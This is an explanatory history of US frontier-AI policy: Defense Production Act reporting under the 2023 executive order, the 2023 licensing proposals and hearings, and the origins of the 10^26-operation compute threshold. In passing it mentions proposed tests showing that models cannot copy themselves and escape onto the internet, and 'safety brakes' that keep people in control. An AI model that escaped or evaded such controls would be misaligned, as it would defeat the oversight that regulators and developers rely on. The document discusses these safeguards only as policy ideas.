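The institute also saw a non-compulsory option in section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies and protects participants from antitrust suits. AI developers could have used it to agree on common safety standards, or on a limit to how fast their training runs grew. The memorandum describes this as a possible "voluntary pseudo-licensing regime".

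A licensing system may have come about by other means. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the Trump administration's new framework for AI models as a "de facto" licensing system. The administration had not published the framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

### What happened to the order and the act

The order gave Commerce 90 days, which ended on 28 January 2024. The department sent out its mandatory survey on 26 January but did not publish the questions. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reported the start of the new requirement on 29 January, the day Commerce proposed the cloud rule.

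The first use of section 705 under the order thus looked much like the Commerce Department's normal practice. The quarterly notifications that Commerce proposed in September 2024 would have departed from that practice by putting the open-ended duty into a regulation. Commerce had not finalized the rule when President Biden left office.

President Trump revoked the whole order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office, although Mehra had written that month that Trump might repeal only part of it. Three days later, Trump told agencies to review everything they had done under the order. Its reporting requirements had no end date, but they lasted about a year because a president can cancel a predecessor's executive order without Congress's approval.

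The revocation left section 705 in place, along with the 2021 order on cloud customers. A later president could demand the same reports again, but only while the Defense Production Act is in force, because section 705 is not among the few provisions that never expire. The act lapsed on 30 September 2025. That November, Congress revived it until 30 January 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2025), and in December it extended the act to 30 September 2026 (updated version, 2026).

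The next extension was shorter still, moving the expiry date to 11 December 2026. It appeared in an August draft, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), and became law at the start of September as part of a stopgap spending bill, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

In April 2026 a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a longer renewal, which would keep the act in force until September 2031. The bill would let the president use Title I only in a declared emergency or disaster. The Congressional Research Service lists milder changes to the information power. The bill would raise the maximum fine to $100,000, still far less than the estimated $50 million cost of training GPT-4, and bar the president from using the power to collect sensitive personal data. Neither change would stop a president from asking AI companies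 for their red-team results again.

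## How did licensing reach the Senate in 2023, and why did it not become law?

Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation in April 2023 and Sam Altman of OpenAI in May told Senate subcommittees that the most capable AI models should need a licence. By September two senators had put the idea into an outline for legislation. Congress never passed a licensing law, and supporters never agreed on which models would need a licence or what a developer would have to do to get one.

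### Matheny's two proposals

Matheny ran RAND, a non-profit that does much of its research for the US government, and had earlier worked on national security and technology in the White House. On 19 April 2023 he testified to the Senate Armed Services Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee. Senator Joe Manchin asked what Congress could do about AI that it had failed to do about the early internet. Matheny answered that the country needed "a licensing regime" (official transcript, *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). It would cover the models companies were building, the compute they used, and trained models that anyone could download.

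He wanted the government to be able to stop developers from freely sharing tools "above a certain size with a certain level of capability", and to demand guarantees of security before anyone deployed them. He worried mainly that others would steal American models and use them to make cyber or biological weapons. He did not specify the size or say who would issue the licences.

Earlier in the same hearing, Matheny had made a milder recommendation, that the government use the Defense Production Act to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models above a certain size. Section 4.2 of the executive order did this under the same act six months later. Matheny's recommendation did not specify the order's thresholds or include its questions about red-team tests, but it combined more parts of the order than any earlier proposal. There is no documented link between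 the recommendation and the order, and Matheny's former job in the White House is only weak evidence of one.

### The hearing of 16 May

Altman was the first to mention licensing at the better-known hearing, held by the Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) records that he suggested, in his opening statement, "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capabilities. This went further than his 2015 blog post, which proposed a regulator but no licence.

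Senator Lindsey Graham took up the idea. He said nobody can just decide to build a nuclear power plant, because a commission licenses the plants and governs how companies build them. He asked Altman whether AI tools should need a licence too, and Altman replied, "Yeah. We've been calling for this".

Senator John Kennedy then asked each witness for two or three specific reforms:

- Altman wanted a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. Models would have to pass set tests before release, for example to show that they could not copy themselves and escape onto the internet. Experts from outside both the company and the agency would check the results.
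- Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University, wanted a safety review before widespread release, like the Food and Drug Administration's review of drugs. An agency would keep watching products after release, with the power to recall them, and the government would pay for more research on AI safety.
- Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, wanted Congress to define the riskiest uses of AI. Companies would have to assess the impact of those uses and disclose their training data and how their models performed.

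Altman and Marcus both wanted a new agency, but they wanted it to regulate different things. Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today". He wanted it for models approaching artificial general intelligence, which he said might take a long time. Marcus worried about products already on the market, and about companies releasing new ones to 100 million people without outside review. Altman's licence would therefore have covered an extremely capable model with a thousand customers, which Marcus's review might not have covered, but not a modest model inside a very popular app.

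Montgomery defended the use-based approach that IBM had promoted since 2020 and said existing agencies should apply it. When Graham pressed her, she conceded that some tools might need a licence. She later agreed with Senator Cory Booker that she could imagine a need for a specialised agency.

The exchange closest to section 4.2 came when Senator Jon Ossoff said that any law would have to define what it regulated. Altman answered that the easiest way, though maybe not the best, was to require a licence above a threshold of compute. He said the threshold would have to change as researchers found more efficient algorithms. He would have preferred a list of dangerous capabilities, which he thought would be more accurate but harder to do. When Ossoff asked for examples, Altman suggested the ability to manipulate people's behaviour or beliefs and the ability to help create new biological agents.

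More than five months before the order, a senator had heard a proposal to impose a legal duty based on training compute, though it specified no unit or figure. The proposal met resistance immediately. *On Congressional Hearings On Artificial Intelligence (May 2023)* (Sinofsky, 2023) called regulating by compute or model size "short-sighted" and compared it to the fear of computer "databanks" in the early 1970s. A disk drive held 30 megabytes in 1980, so a limit based on 1980 storage would soon have covered every office computer. This is a good argument against a fixed threshold, but Altman had said that his threshold would change.

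### Microsoft and *Frontier AI Regulation*

Microsoft, OpenAI's main commercial partner, published its own plan nine days after the hearing. According to Fortune's *Microsoft president says the U.S. must create an A.I. regulatory agency* (2023), the company thought existing law could handle most AI applications, but it wanted a new agency to license the most capable general-purpose models and the data centres that trained and ran them. In 2018 it had asked only for laws on facial recognition.

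Microsoft's plan, *Governing AI*, describes another licence in more detail, this one covering AI systems that control critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water supplies. Developers would have to build in a "safety brake", a way for people to stop the system. Operators could run these systems only in licensed data centres, which would provide a separate way to keep people in control if the brake failed. A power company could build its own data centre and apply for a licence instead of renting from Microsoft.

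Microsoft would have needed licences itself. It had built a supercomputer in Iowa with more than 10,000 advanced AI chips for OpenAI's exclusive use. It was also one of the few companies that could easily afford to comply.

*Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues, made the fullest case for licensing. They quoted Matheny's answer to Manchin in a footnote and cited the May hearing. They argued that fines punish a company after the harm has happened, whereas a licence can prevent it. Governments already require permission in aviation, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking.

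A *deployment licence* would work like drug approval. A developer would have to show that its model met a set of safety standards before releasing it widely. Anderljung and colleagues thought this might be inadequate for models that could cause harm on a large scale, and considered adding a *development licence*. They had several reasons:

- Someone might steal or leak a model before its release.
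- Companies let staff and paid testers use a model before launch, so it is hard to say when development ends and deployment begins.
- A developer might never release a model at all, but use it internally to create other things to sell.

To get a development licence, a company might have to show that it could protect its model from theft. Governments already control some dangerous things that nobody intends to sell. American laboratories, for example, must register with the government before they possess certain pathogens, such as the bacterium that causes anthrax.

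Anderljung and colleagues did not recommend licences for the models of 2023, warning that this could burden developers out of proportion to the risk. They thought licensing was justified only if there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches seemed inadequate. They said governments could start by encouraging safety standards and gathering information from developers. They admitted that their definition of frontier AI was too imprecise for a regulation, and suggested treating a very large amount of compute as an initial sign that a model might qualify.

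### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, led the subcommittee that had heard Altman. They announced a framework for legislation on 8 September 2023. AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) reproduces the text, and the first of its five paragraphs covers licensing. An independent body would register companies that developed "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. To get a licence, companies would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing their data and reporting harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants, and state attorneys general might help to enforce the rules.

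The framework did not define "sophisticated", mention compute, or specify whether a company needed the licence before training a model or only before releasing it. Its example was a model already on sale, though Altman had advised against licensing the models of the day, as had Anderljung and colleagues.

| Proposal, 2023 | What would need permission | What would trigger the rule | Would it cover models like GPT-4? |
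|---|---|---|---|
| Matheny, April | Sharing and deploying models | Size and capability | Not stated |
| Altman, May | Developing and releasing models | Capability, or compute as an easier substitute | No |
| Marcus, May | Releasing a product very widely | Number of users | Yes, if released to enough people |
| Microsoft, May | Models, and the data centres that train and run them | High capability | Not stated |
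| Anderljung and colleagues, July | Deployment, and perhaps development | Possible dangerous capabilities | No |
| Blumenthal and Hawley, September | Developing models | Generality, or a high-risk use | Yes |

Unlike the agencies that Scherer and Tutt had designed, all of these proposals except Marcus's would license a model, or even its training, and not only a product or a use. A company would need a development licence even for a model it never released. The framework combined the two approaches by including facial recognition, the kind of use that Scherer and Tutt had in mind.

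Microsoft endorsed the framework within days. Its *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023) called the framework a sensible balance between protecting the public and advancing innovation. Daniel Colson, who ran an AI policy institute, said that licences for training and deployment were among safety advocates' most important aims, according to The Fashion Law's *As Governments Focus on AI, U.S. Senators Introduce Bipartisan Framework*.

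### Would licences protect the leading companies?

Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for free markets, published *Congress should not create Sam Altman's regulatory moat for AI* in the week of the May hearing. The group argued that OpenAI could support licensing because it already had billions of dollars in backing, while a small rival with a better product might stay small to avoid the cost of complying.

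Altman had told the senators that OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders should be regulated more strictly than start-ups, researchers and open-source developers. This would protect a company that never trains a very large model, but it would do less for one trying to overtake OpenAI, because the challenger would need a licence just as it became a serious competitor.

Regulators can also come to serve the companies they oversee. Marcus raised this danger at the hearing, and Hawley said it usually happened to federal agencies. He suggested letting people harmed by AI sue the companies instead. Marcus replied that lawsuits could take a decade and that existing law had gaps, for instance on misinformation produced in bulk. The September framework included both licences and a right to sue, along with strict conflict-of-interest rules for the regulator's staff.

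Those strict rules might have made it harder for the agency to hire experts, because many of the people who best understood the largest models worked for the companies that built them. Blumenthal warned that companies would "run circles around" an agency without enough scientific expertise.

Americans for Prosperity also feared that officials would use licences to control speech, for example by refusing to license a conservative chatbot. Officials would have little room to do this if licences depended only on tests for weapons-related abilities. But Altman suggested two triggers for requiring a licence, and one was the ability to influence people's beliefs, which an official could apply to almost any persuasive chatbot.

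Finally, the group argued that existing agencies were enough. Four of them, including the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, had announced in April 2023 that they would enforce their laws against AI companies. Those laws helped when a company used AI to discriminate in lending, but they did little to address a dangerous model that nobody had yet put to use. Senator Chris Coons added that the agencies lacked money and many of the powers they needed.

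### Could anyone enforce them?

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubted that licensing would work even if the regulator was honest and competent. In Normal Tech's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, they pointed out that malicious developers could train models without a licence. Governments could monitor data centres for large training runs, but as training became cheaper they would have to monitor more of them, in more countries. A compute threshold might make this more feasible, but would gain governments "a few years of time" at most.

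Kapoor and Narayanan gave the example of Falcon, one of the best open models of the day. Falcon was trained on 384 A100 chips for 60 days, or about 553,000 chip-hours. At $1.44 per chip-hour, the lowest price they found, that comes to about $800,000. Thousands of organisations could afford this, too many for any regulator to watch.

But Falcon was much smaller than the models that Altman wanted to license. If its chips ran at 30% of their peak speed, its training took about 1.9 × 10^23 operations, which is less than GPT-3's training took and less than 1/500 of the threshold in the executive order. The example is good evidence against licensing every capable model, but weaker evidence against licensing only the largest training runs, which need thousands of chips and are harder to hide. Altman told the senators that the companies at the frontier were easier to watch because there were few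 of them. Whether a few years would be worth the trouble depends on how people use them, as with any compute threshold.

Kapoor and Narayanan also argued that licences could make AI more dangerous by leaving everyone dependent on a few models. A security flaw in one model would affect thousands of apps. If every employer screened applicants with the same model, someone it rated badly might not get an interview anywhere. They wanted many academics, companies and non-profits to develop and examine the most advanced models, because experience in computer security suggests that openness exposes flaws better than secrecy.

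Supporters of licensing disagreed about open models. Altman wanted to protect open-source developers, while Matheny wanted licences partly to stop the most capable models from being given away. Anderljung and colleagues give an example that supports Matheny. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a language model whose weights it shared only with researchers who applied for access. Within a week, some users had posted the weights on several websites. Openness helps people find ordinary faults and biases, which developers can correct in the next version, but it is much riskier when a model could help someone make a weapon.

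### Why the executive order stopped at reporting

The order probably contains no licence mainly because the Defense Production Act let officials demand information but not withhold permission, though the order itself gives no reason. In his testimony, Matheny likewise recommended reports under an existing act but spoke of licensing as something the country still needed to create.

Officials also had no agreed test to base a licence on. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung and colleagues wrote that nobody yet had a comprehensive set of methods for evaluating dangerous capabilities. A regulator can collect imperfect test results and learn from them, but refusing a licence because of an unreliable test could cost a company hundreds of millions of dollars and would make a lawsuit likely. The administration required reports and ordered guidance on testing, which were roughly the first steps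 the paper had recommended.

Public opposition does not seem to have been the obstacle. Anderljung and colleagues cite an April 2023 survey in which 70% of Americans supported requiring approval for certain AI systems before release. But respondents were judging a general idea and did not have to decide which companies it would apply to.

### Licensing after 2023

Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). A year after the framework was announced, AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, still listed it as a proposal. Two other senators, Republican Todd Young and Democrat Maria Cantwell, also planned a bill, according to IAPP's *US senators to introduce legislation creating licensing regime for advanced AI systems*. Their bill would have required licences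 only for deploying advanced models.

In 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a different bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would set up a testing programme at the Department of Energy and require developers of the most advanced systems to take part before release. The bill is narrower than the 2023 framework, which also covered facial recognition and other high-risk uses, but it would still place a government condition on release, which the executive order did not.

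Congress had not passed any of these proposals by December 2026. President Trump's testing order of June 2026 explicitly ruled out using its provisions to create a mandatory licence.

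## Where did the figure of 10^26 operations come from?

The figure probably came from RAND, whose president, Jason Matheny, had called for AI licences in April 2023. On 22 June he told a House committee that companies should have to report training runs of, for example, more than 10^26 operations. That is the earliest known public proposal to attach a legal duty to this number. RAND staff then helped to draft the executive order. No official is known to have explained publicly why the order used 10^26, so we have to infer the reason from earlier proposals and the size of models at the time.

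### From tracking chips to a number

Matheny (2023) made his first suggestion that year on 8 March, in *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*. He asked a Senate committee to consider treating AI hardware as critical infrastructure, and to consider rules for tracking where it went and what people used it for, but he gave no number. In April he asked for reports on computing clusters, training runs and trained models above a certain size, again without giving figures.

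He gave them in June. Matheny (2023), in *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, proposed that companies report:

- clusters of more than 1,000 AI chips;
- training runs of more than 10^26 operations;
- trained models with more than 100 billion parameters.

He introduced these with "e.g.", so they were illustrations rather than firm recommendations. Even so, an official could have copied the second almost unchanged into section 4.2, the central part of the order, because it specified a unit, a figure, a duty to report and who had to report.

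### An unsigned memo

Two of Matheny's three figures also appear in a memo called *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security License Requirements*, which has no name or date on it. Its writer cites a research paper from April 2023 and describes a government request for comments from the same month as recent, so it dates from April 2023 or later. It proposes licences at three stages:

1. **Hardware.** Anyone gathering more than about 1,000 advanced AI chips would need a licence. They would have to show that their cybersecurity was good enough, and would have to watch for large training runs on the chips and report them.
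2. **Creation.** A developer would need a licence for a training run above, for example, 10^27 "bit operations". It would have to use methods that made the model less likely to design weapons, reveal nuclear secrets or escape as a computer worm.
3. **Proliferation.** After an independent evaluation, the developer would need another licence to release the model. A simple trigger for this review would be size, such as 100 billion parameters. The requirements would be lighter for a chatbot that stayed on the company's own computers than for a model anyone could download.

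Each stage was meant to cover cases that another missed. A developer could avoid the second licence by training a model in several segments, each below the limit, but the finished model would still need the third because it would have 100 billion parameters. Regulators would be unable to police release alone, because a developer can publish a model just by uploading a file. The writer conceded that none of the licences would stop someone from fine-tuning a published model at home.

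The memo also cites the information-gathering section of the Defense Production Act by its US Code number. It describes using that section to track AI hardware, and perhaps training, as "a novel, though credible" step. The order later relied on this act.

Several things connect the memo to RAND. On 19 September 2023, Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, warned a Senate subcommittee that AI could speed up the spread of several kinds of weapon, "progressively more general intelligence, and other threats not yet conceived" (Alstott, 2023, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*). The memo contains nearly the same sentence. The memo's chip and parameter figures match those in Matheny's June testimony. Like the memo, Matheny's call for licences in April covered computing hardware, models under development and the release of finished models.

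So the memo and the testimony very probably have a common source. But shared wording doesn't prove who wrote it first, and RAND staff could have borrowed from someone else's memo. The scheme certainly circulated, because the 2024 legal study *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* is organised around the same three stages, with the same names.

### What is a bit operation?

The memo does not define its unit. The most likely meaning is the number of operations multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. The export rule of October 2022 scored chips in a similar way, by multiplying their speed by bit length, and the memo's writer refers to the chips that the United States was then keeping from China and Russia. Under this reading, the memo's threshold converts as follows:

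10^27 ÷ 16 ≈ 6 × 10^25 operations on 16-bit numbers

10^27 ÷ 8 ≈ 1.3 × 10^26 operations on 8-bit numbers

A computer scientist might instead read "bit operation" as a single logical step on one or two bits. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes a hundred or more such steps, so 10^27 steps would amount to at most 10^25 multiplications. The first reading fits better, because the memo describes its threshold as "just beyond the current frontier", and 10^25 multiplications would probably have been less than OpenAI used for GPT-4.

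One of the two converted figures is above 10^26 and the other is below it, but both round to 10^26 as the nearest power of ten. Matheny's June figure may be the memo's threshold in a more familiar unit. Both this and the link to the export rule are inferences, because neither document explains its number.

If the unit did change, the change affected how quickly a developer could reach the threshold. AI chips typically perform 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so a developer that switches to 8-bit numbers can reach the order's threshold in about half the time. Its count of bit operations, the memo's unit, would grow no faster than before. The memo's unit is therefore a closer measure of how much hardware a developer uses and for how long, but the order's unit is easier to explain and matches the published research on scaling.

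### The same figure in other hands

OpenAI also proposed a threshold in May 2023, but gave no figure. In the post *Governance of superintelligence*, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for the most powerful AI. Any project above a certain threshold of capability, or of "resources like compute", would come under an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, and restrict their deployment. Companies and open-source projects below the threshold would be exempt from this kind of regulation.

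The post shows that OpenAI's leaders accepted compute as a possible trigger, but nobody could have derived 10^26 from it, because OpenAI's threshold was for systems more powerful than any technology yet created, which the three men thought might arrive within ten years. Matheny's was for training runs that companies might start within months.

The number next appeared in July, in an appendix to *Frontier AI Regulation*. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that a simple rule could treat any foundation model trained with more than, for example, 10^26 operations as potentially dangerous, and they suggested exempting models below that amount. A paper with 24 authors usually takes more than a few weeks to write, so the figure was probably already circulating when Matheny gave it to Congress.

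They had no evidence that danger began at 10^26 operations. They did not think any general-purpose model of the time was dangerous enough to need the rules they were considering, and they knew of no rigorous way to predict which future model would be. They could say only that models trained with more compute tended to have more abilities. They made no definite recommendation but discussed two changes to a simple threshold. One was to lower it by formula as new models did better on standard tests. The other was to put some limits on publishing models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold amount, because someone else could download such a model and train it past the threshold.

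In September Alstott proposed that developers of models above 10^26 operations be required to protect them from theft and undergo independent assessments before, during and after training, much as the Federal Aviation Administration reviews rocket launches. The government could hold back a model that was not safe enough. The order kept his threshold but used it for reporting instead of imposing these requirements.

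### How far above GPT-4?

Alstott also explained the number to the senators, and he is the only person known to have been close to the drafting who has done so. He said that 10^26 operations was "several times larger than any AI system made before".

GPT-4, released that March, was probably the largest such system. OpenAI did not publish the model's training compute, but outside researchers usually put it at about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. The estimated training cost of $50 million provides a rough check. Jack Clark of Anthropic later calculated that 10^26 operations on A100 chips would cost $119 million at 80 cents per chip-hour. At that price, $50 million would buy about 4 × 10^25 operations, and fewer if OpenAI paid more per chip-hour. Both estimates are well below the threshold, so Alstott's "several times" is about right.

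If the drafters wanted a round number that covered the next generation of models but not the current one, they had little choice but 10^26. A threshold of 10^25 would have included GPT-4, and 10^27 was about 50 times GPT-4's compute. GPT-4 had finished training in August 2022. If training compute kept doubling every 5.7 months, as researchers had estimated in 2022, the first reports would have been due in autumn 2023 under a threshold of 10^26 and in spring 2025 under 10^27.

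This explains why the number is a good marker for the frontier in 2023, but it is not a reason to think that models become dangerous at that level. Choosing a more exact threshold, such as 5 × 10^25 or 3 × 10^26, would have required evidence that nobody had.

### Fitting the cluster to the training run

From June to October, the training figure stayed the same, but the figure for clusters grew about fiftyfold. The order's two thresholds are consistent with each other, since a cluster exactly at the limit would finish a run of 10^26 operations in about 12 days at full speed, or 39 days at 30% of full speed, which is a realistic length for a large training run.

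The earlier pairs of figures did not fit together this way. The table shows how long a cluster at each hardware threshold would take to reach the matching training threshold. The times are based on chips that can perform 2 × 10^15 operations per second but run at 30% of that speed. Tim Fist used the 2 × 10^15 figure when he estimated that the order's cluster would contain 50,000 chips.

| Source | Cluster | Training run | Time needed |
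|---|---|---|---|
| Unsigned memo, April 2023 or later | 1,000 chips | 10^27 bit operations (1.3 × 10^26 at 8 bits) | 6.6 years |
| Matheny, June | 1,000 chips | 10^26 operations | 5.3 years |
| Alstott, September | 10,000 chips | 10^26 operations | 6 months |
| Executive order, October | About 50,000 chips | 10^26 operations | 39 days |

Under the first two proposals, many organisations would have had to license or report clusters that could not produce a covered model in any useful time. By October the drafters had apparently calculated this and raised the hardware threshold to match the training run. They seem to have kept the training threshold fixed and adjusted the rest of the scheme to fit it. The requirement for networking above 100 gigabits per second and the limit to a single data centre have no counterpart in any of the three earlier proposals.

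The origin of the lower threshold for biological models, 10^23 operations, is harder to trace. Neither Matheny nor Alstott mentioned it in these testimonies, although Alstott spent much of his on the danger of engineered pandemics. The memo noted that a few kinds of specialised data could speed up the design of biological weapons, and recommended addressing them separately. Neither the memo nor Heim and Anderljung's 2022 proposal for separate thresholds by field contains the 10^23 figure.

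### RAND's part in the drafting

The evidence about who wrote section 4.2 is mostly second-hand. Much of it is in a hostile letter that Senator Ted Cruz (2024), the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, sent to Matheny on 13 September 2024. According to Cruz, Matheny acknowledged a few days before President Biden signed the order that RAND had helped the White House draft it. Cruz also cited a December 2023 Politico article, which reported that a senior information scientist at RAND and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had been particularly involved in section 4. Alstott gave his title as senior information scientist in his testimony. A RAND spokesperson described the work more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions.

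These accounts agree that RAND contributed but disagree about how much it wrote. That disagreement hardly affects the question of where the number came from, since even a short list of recommendations could have included 10^26. RAND staff had proposed the figure to Congress twice in the four months before the order, and RAND then advised the people who adopted it. This is close to a documented link, and it is stronger evidence than there is for any other possible source. A RAND draft containing the number, or a drafter's statement that it came from RAND, would settle the question.

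Cruz went further and wrote that the order captured all six recommendations in Alstott's testimony, which is an exaggeration. The order dealt with most of the same subjects, including the screening of synthetic DNA. But Alstott wanted companies to keep their models secure, while section 4.2 only made them report their security measures. He also wanted independent assessors with the power to delay a release, which the order did not provide. He wanted owners of large clusters to check the identity of anyone running a very large computation, but the order's cloud provisions covered only foreign customers.

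The letter's larger accusation was that the order served the leading AI companies and helped the government control speech. Cruz pointed out that Matheny was one of five members of a trust that oversees Anthropic, and that Open Philanthropy had given RAND $16 million in 2023. These are real conflicts of interest that readers of RAND's advice should know about. But a threshold of 10^26 put the reporting duty on the few richest developers and spared their smaller rivals, which counts against the claim that it favoured the leaders. Section 4.2 also set no rules about what companies' models could output.

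RAND also had personal connections to the White House. Matheny and Alstott had both worked there on technology policy, Matheny from March 2021 to June 2022, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). The newspaper obtained documents showing that he hired Ben Buchanan, later the president's special adviser on AI, from the Georgetown research centre that Matheny had founded. Georgetown continued to pay Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university. Buchanan replied that he had followed all the ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The documents make it easier to see how a RAND proposal would have reached the right officials, but they concern hiring, not the order's text.

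### What the officials said

Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff, led the work on the order. *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, a profile based partly on two interviews with him, describes meetings on AI three times a week in the Roosevelt Room, which the national security adviser and the director of the White House science office regularly attended. The president had asked his cabinet to study, among other things, how to classify the power of new AI models, so officials did discuss the problem the threshold was supposed to solve. The profile does not mention the threshold.

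Reed's priorities make it unlikely that he was the source of the number. He said that voice cloning kept him awake, and described the White House as "just as worried about what scammers can do" as about home-made biological weapons. A program that imitates a voice needs a tiny fraction of 10^26 operations. The threshold suited the concerns of the national security specialists much better.

Buchanan discussed the order at length in a December 2024 conversation at CSIS and called its approach "a light touch". That is consistent with a threshold above every existing model, but he didn't explain in his remarks on the order why the threshold was 10^26 operations. The Center for a New American Security reported that administration officials said they meant to cover future systems, which is the closest thing to an official rationale. It explains why the threshold was higher than GPT-4's compute,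 but not why it was five times higher instead of two or 20.

### The number in later laws

The European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations is a tenth of the American one, which makes a large difference to who has to comply. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Clark worked out the cost of reaching each. He assumed Nvidia H100 chips that could perform 2 × 10^15 operations per second, ran at 40% of that speed and cost $2 an hour. Each chip would do 2.88 × 10^18 operations an hour, so a run of 10^26 would take 34.7 million chip-hours and cost $69 million. Adding 50% for bugs and failed attempts brought the total to $104 million, or $10.4 million for the European threshold.

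Very few companies had spent $100 million on one training run, while many, probably including the French start-up Mistral, had spent $10 million. Clark predicted that the EU would regulate far more companies than it expected. Later forecasts for the European Commission made the same outcome look likely, and came with a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10^26.

California's Senate Bill 1047 used the American figure and added a second test. According to KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, an Associated Press article from 2024, a model would also have to cost at least $100 million. By Clark's estimate, the two tests were almost the same at the time, but the cost test would have raised the compute threshold automatically as hardware got cheaper. If the price of computing halved, a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $52 million and fall outside the bill, which would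 then apply only to runs nearly twice as large.

Scott Wiener, the bill's author, defended the figure as a clear way to exclude models that people had already tested and found unable to cause critical harm. Alstott's reasoning was the same, but applied to the models of a year earlier. Ben Horowitz, a venture capitalist, asked what would happen if curing cancer turned out to take 10^26 operations. His objection has some force against a rule that could stop a training run, but very little against the order, which would have let the developer continue after filing a report. Yacine Jernite of the AI company Hugging Face thought people had proposed the metric in good faith, but said it was already becoming obsolete because smaller models were improving and widely used products could do harm whatever their size.

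The article also mistakenly describes the threshold as 10^26 operations per second. A computer that fast would be as powerful as a million of the clusters that the order required owners to report. The mistake is easy to make, since most earlier legal limits on computing applied to speed.

California's governor vetoed the bill in September 2024. California and New York later enacted narrower laws for developers of frontier models, and both laws again start from an amount of training compute. At the federal level, the Biden administration reused 10^26 in its export rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration abandoned before companies had to comply. The European threshold applies to models on the market today, and since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to enforce the duties that come with it.
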